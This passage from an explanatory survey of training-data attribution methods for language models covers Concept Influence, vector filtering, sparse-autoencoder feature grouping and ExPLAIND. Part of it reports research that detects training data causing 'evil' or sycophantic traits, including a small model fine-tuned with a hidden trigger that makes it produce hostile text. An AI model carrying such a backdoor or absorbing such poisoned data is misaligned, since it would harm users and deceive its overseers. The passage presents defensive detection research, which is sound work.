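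Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets and both traits. The comparison slightly favours Concept Influence, because the direction $v$ already encodes what the researchers mean by "evil", while ordinary influence functions get this information from a few evil answers.

The fast methods did well when the training data resembled the behaviour under test. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference was the best method on the opinions and the medical advice. But the vector filter sometimes completely failed to find the harmful mathematics examples. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so its activations may be nearly unrelated to the "evil" direction even if training on it moves the model in that direction. A method that includes gradients can detect this effect.

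Kowal and colleagues also tried ordinary training data, a collection of volunteer-written conversations between people and an assistant. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best result. Trained on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions, with an evil score of 0.8. Training on so little data may itself have kept the evil score low, but this result gives no reason to use the slower methods.

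### Grouping the training examples by concept

A ranked list of training examples doesn't show what the examples have in common. Kowal and colleagues identified common features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They added up the influence of all the training examples in which each feature was active.

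One answer recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. For this answer, ordinary influence functions gave high ranks to features such as "legal terms" and "tax relief", while Concept Influence gave high ranks to features related to slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. This grouping is the closest that Kowal and colleagues come to TFA, because it describes the content that makes training examples influential. However, it describes topics instead of words, and a feature can rank highly just because it occurs in the same examples as the real cause. Filtering the data by the Concept Influence groups also changed the evil score more than filtering by the ordinary influence groups, which is better evidence than the labels alone.

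Having to choose a concept in advance is a limitation, but a small experiment suggests a way around it. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter model to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared. They compared the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning and used the new features as directions, without looking at the trigger. The resulting scores separated the examples with the trigger from the harmless ones almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946 out of 1.

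### Data, components and training steps together

*ExPLAIND*, by Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), divides a prediction three ways at once: among the training examples, the model's parameters and the steps of training. For $N$ steps, the decomposition is

$$f_{\theta_N}(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) - \sum_{k}\sum_{s}\sum_{i} \psi(s, i, z_k, x) - R(x)$$

Here $f_{\theta_0}$ is the untrained model, and $R$ is the effect of weight decay. The term $\psi$ is the sensitivity of the output to parameter $i$ during step $s$, multiplied by how far example $z_k$ moved that parameter in that step. The contribution of a layer or a training example is the sum of its terms.

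TracIn also sums over training steps, but it uses the gradient at a single point. Eichin and colleagues average the gradient along each step, which makes the decomposition exact, and they account for the momentum and scaling of the optimisers used in practice. When they averaged over 100 points per step, the sum reproduced every classification decision of three small networks, but with 10 points it reproduced only 75% of a small transformer's decisions.

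They also applied the method to EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. Using 37 saved checkpoints and a simulated batch of training data at each, they found that MLP layers accounted for most of the early learning and that attention layers became more important after about 60,000 steps. To keep the computation manageable, they first added up the gradients of all the training texts, so the results describe components and training steps but not individual texts.

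Like TracIn, *ExPLAIND* describes one training run, and even an exact description of one run doesn't predict what another would have done. Eichin and colleagues tested it on this kind of prediction with two small image datasets. It did about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, but none of the methods did well. Eichin and colleagues do not present their data scores as causal.

*ExPLAIND* also leaves out the input features, which are half of a hybrid explanation. Eichin and colleagues name DualXDA as a framework that joins data attribution with input attribution. Their own decomposition could be extended to input features, because its proof works for any differentiable function of the parameters. Applied to the saliency of "best", it would show which training steps and which reviews made the classifier sensitive to the word.

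Zhang and colleagues propose such exchanges when they argue for unifying feature, data and component attribution. Integrated gradients and TracIn, for example, both sum gradients along a path, so an improvement to one may carry over to the other. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge the opposing view that the fields have done well separately and that each has its own competitors. Data attribution, for instance, competes with other ways of selecting training data.

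The proposal is more useful as a research agenda than as evidence, since Zhang and colleagues run no experiment that combines the three kinds of attribution. They leave open when different kinds support or contradict each other. For example, saliency scores might show no reliance on a sensitive word while a group of neurons encodes the corresponding bias. Han and colleagues used token deletion to test whether saliency and influence agree in BERT, and their results differed between sentiment and inference. An equivalent test on a large language model would compare the salient words of a prompt with the highest-scoring tokens in its influential training texts.
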